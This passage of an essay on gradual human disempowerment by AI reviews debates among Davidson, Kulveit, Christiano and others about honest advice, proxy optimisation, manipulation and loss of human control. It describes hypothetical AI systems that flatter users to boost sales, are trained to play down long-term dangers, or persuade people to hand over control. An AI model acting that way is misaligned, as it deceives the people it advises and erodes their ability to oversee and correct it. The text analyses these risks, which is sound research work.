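Giving a whole society honest advice on questions whose answers can't be measured is a larger version of helping Bob decide how to vote. Part I assumes that developers can't yet build systems for such tasks. If they could build an adviser that reliably told people whether a policy would lead to the society they want, they could use its judgement to train their other systems. The police service would then be scored on the adviser's assessment of how well it served residents, and the best score in the toy model would come from splitting the effort equally between answering calls and earning trust.

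Assuming honest advice therefore comes close to assuming that the problem is already solved, but part of the problem could remain. The adviser may be too slow or expensive to assess every patrol, so the city would still use proxies for most decisions. A rival might do better with cheaper systems, and people may ignore good advice.

Davidson's dispute with *Gradual Disempowerment* is largely about how much influence people would keep. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small group holding all the power. In his view, people would still own capital after losing their wages, and AI could invest it for them. As the main buyers of culture, they would shape what AI produced. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Most importantly,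 the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would have truthful, superhuman assistants warning them that they were about to lose everything, and they would find a way to stop. Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved, but guesses that they are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

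Kulveit answered in the comments that whether the scenario needs misalignment depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks it doesn't if an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well, but that it does if an aligned system is one that carries out what humanity would want after ideal reflection. A system aligned in the first sense will flatter its users if its developer wants more sales, so that kind of alignment doesn't guarantee honest advice.

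Kulveit also denied that a few dozen people control states and large companies, since the person nominally in charge often serves the institution. His example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which still collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in it. Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power smoothly, since Charles I was beheaded and Parliament overthrew James II. If so, the example is closer to a violent takeover followed by prudent surrender than to a slow drift.

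One of Kulveit's co-authors conceded that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to prevent failures of coordination, but asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today. Another doubted that knowing the truth would be enough. A leader who received honest advice and understood it might still let an AI take over in a hundred years in return for wealth and power until then. Each leader who took such a deal would put pressure on the others to do the same, because they need power in the short term to have any later.

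Davidson then tried to make the strongest case against his own position. In the version where alignment is solved, companies could build truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer to hear that they and their political side are right. Warnings about the distant future make the companies look bad, so they train their systems to play down the danger and eventually come to believe the reassurance themselves. A few people still want the truth, but they own less than 1 percent of the world's wealth and lose any vote on what to do with the rest.

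He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still didn't think the risk was large. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and he thinks this truthfulness may well carry over to questions they can't check. Ngo had much the same hope, and Christiano's doubts about it apply here too.

This version depends on corrupted communication, because the disaster happens when nobody receives honest advice. The advice is corrupted because it follows a proxy, what customers like in the short term. So even if we remove misalignment from the scenario, the most plausible remaining way to lose control involves manipulation.

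If people did have honest advice and handed over control anyway, it is less clear that anything would have gone wrong. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, since humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He noted that the industrial revolution reduced the relative power of the aristocracy, and that people don't generally regard this as bad. But the aristocracy lost influence to other people with lives and hopes of their own, whereas in Part I influence goes to systems pursuing measures that were only stand-ins for something else. Barnett's comparison works if the systems that take over value things worth valuing, which the story assumes they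 mostly don't.

### When manipulation is the remaining weakness

Manipulation may matter most in a world where alignment has gone well. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano considered whether people with aligned AI could keep their share of influence against unaligned AI. People could have their own AI copy whatever an unaligned system does to gain influence, and decide later how to use that influence. If this worked in the growth illustration, the resources under human judgement would grow by 10 percent a year like the rest, and people would still hold 95 percent of the total after a century.

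Christiano treats manipulation as an exception to the assumption that people with aligned AI can copy a rival's strategies. If a rival persuades the owners of an aligned system to want something else, the system will faithfully pursue the new goal. The owners can't copy this strategy, because a machine with a fixed aim can't be talked out of it the way a person can. Honest communication would prevent this kind of attack, and it would help much more here than in Part I, where people's own AI can't serve their real goals in the first place.

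The assumption could also fail without deception. Wei Dai objected in the comments that people make mistakes in pursuing what they want, so an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that fully understands its goal and plans far ahead. Christiano replied that he had in mind broad instructions, such as acquiring influence that the owner can use flexibly, rather than specific ones like starting a car company. He agreed that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and said this probably belonged on his list of failures. People could make that mistake on their own, although someone could also easily mislead them into it.

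### Corrupted discourse without proxy optimization

We can also test the reverse case, corrupted discourse without proxy optimization. This is harder to find, since most experiments on misleading AI involve training for votes, sales or ratings, which are proxies. A pure case needs a deliberate manipulator, such as a government or sect that knows what it wants people to believe and doesn't care about ratings.

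Suppose such a group convinces the city that trust in the police is worthless, and residents sincerely ask for all the effort to go into answering calls. The toy model gives 1.00 under the first formula and 0 under the second, as it did when the service maximized an honest score, but the remedy is different. Here, somebody only has to change residents' minds, and the police will follow their new instructions. A city that rewarded the police for an honest score would have to find a way to reward what it can't measure, even after everyone understood the problem.

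Corrupted discourse alone seems more likely to lead to bad government than to a permanent loss of human control. The manipulators are people and they remain in control, so the result is closer to the concentration of power that Davidson worries about. It can last a long time. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing both policy and attitudes to smoking. But as long as institutions need people to run them, beliefs that ruin those people also weaken whoever relies on their work.

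The exception is persuading people to hand over control itself. One of the paper's authors told Davidson that the most concerning possibility was that arguments for giving AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible, would win the public debate. People could then lose control while their economic position was still strong and without any proxy failing. A commenter compared this to eighteenth-century France, where the royal court read Voltaire and some aristocrats came to sincerely agree that they should have less power.

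The same commenter thought people might resist better than the aristocrats did. Witty writers were scarce then, so the court put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions. If AI makes engaging writing nearly free, groups arguing for human control might hold people's attention with 1 percent of what their opponents spend, and readers might prefer their side. Participants in the persuasion experiments usually heard only one side. Whether 1 percent would be enough depends on whether people still come across these groups' arguments once an AI system chooses what they read.
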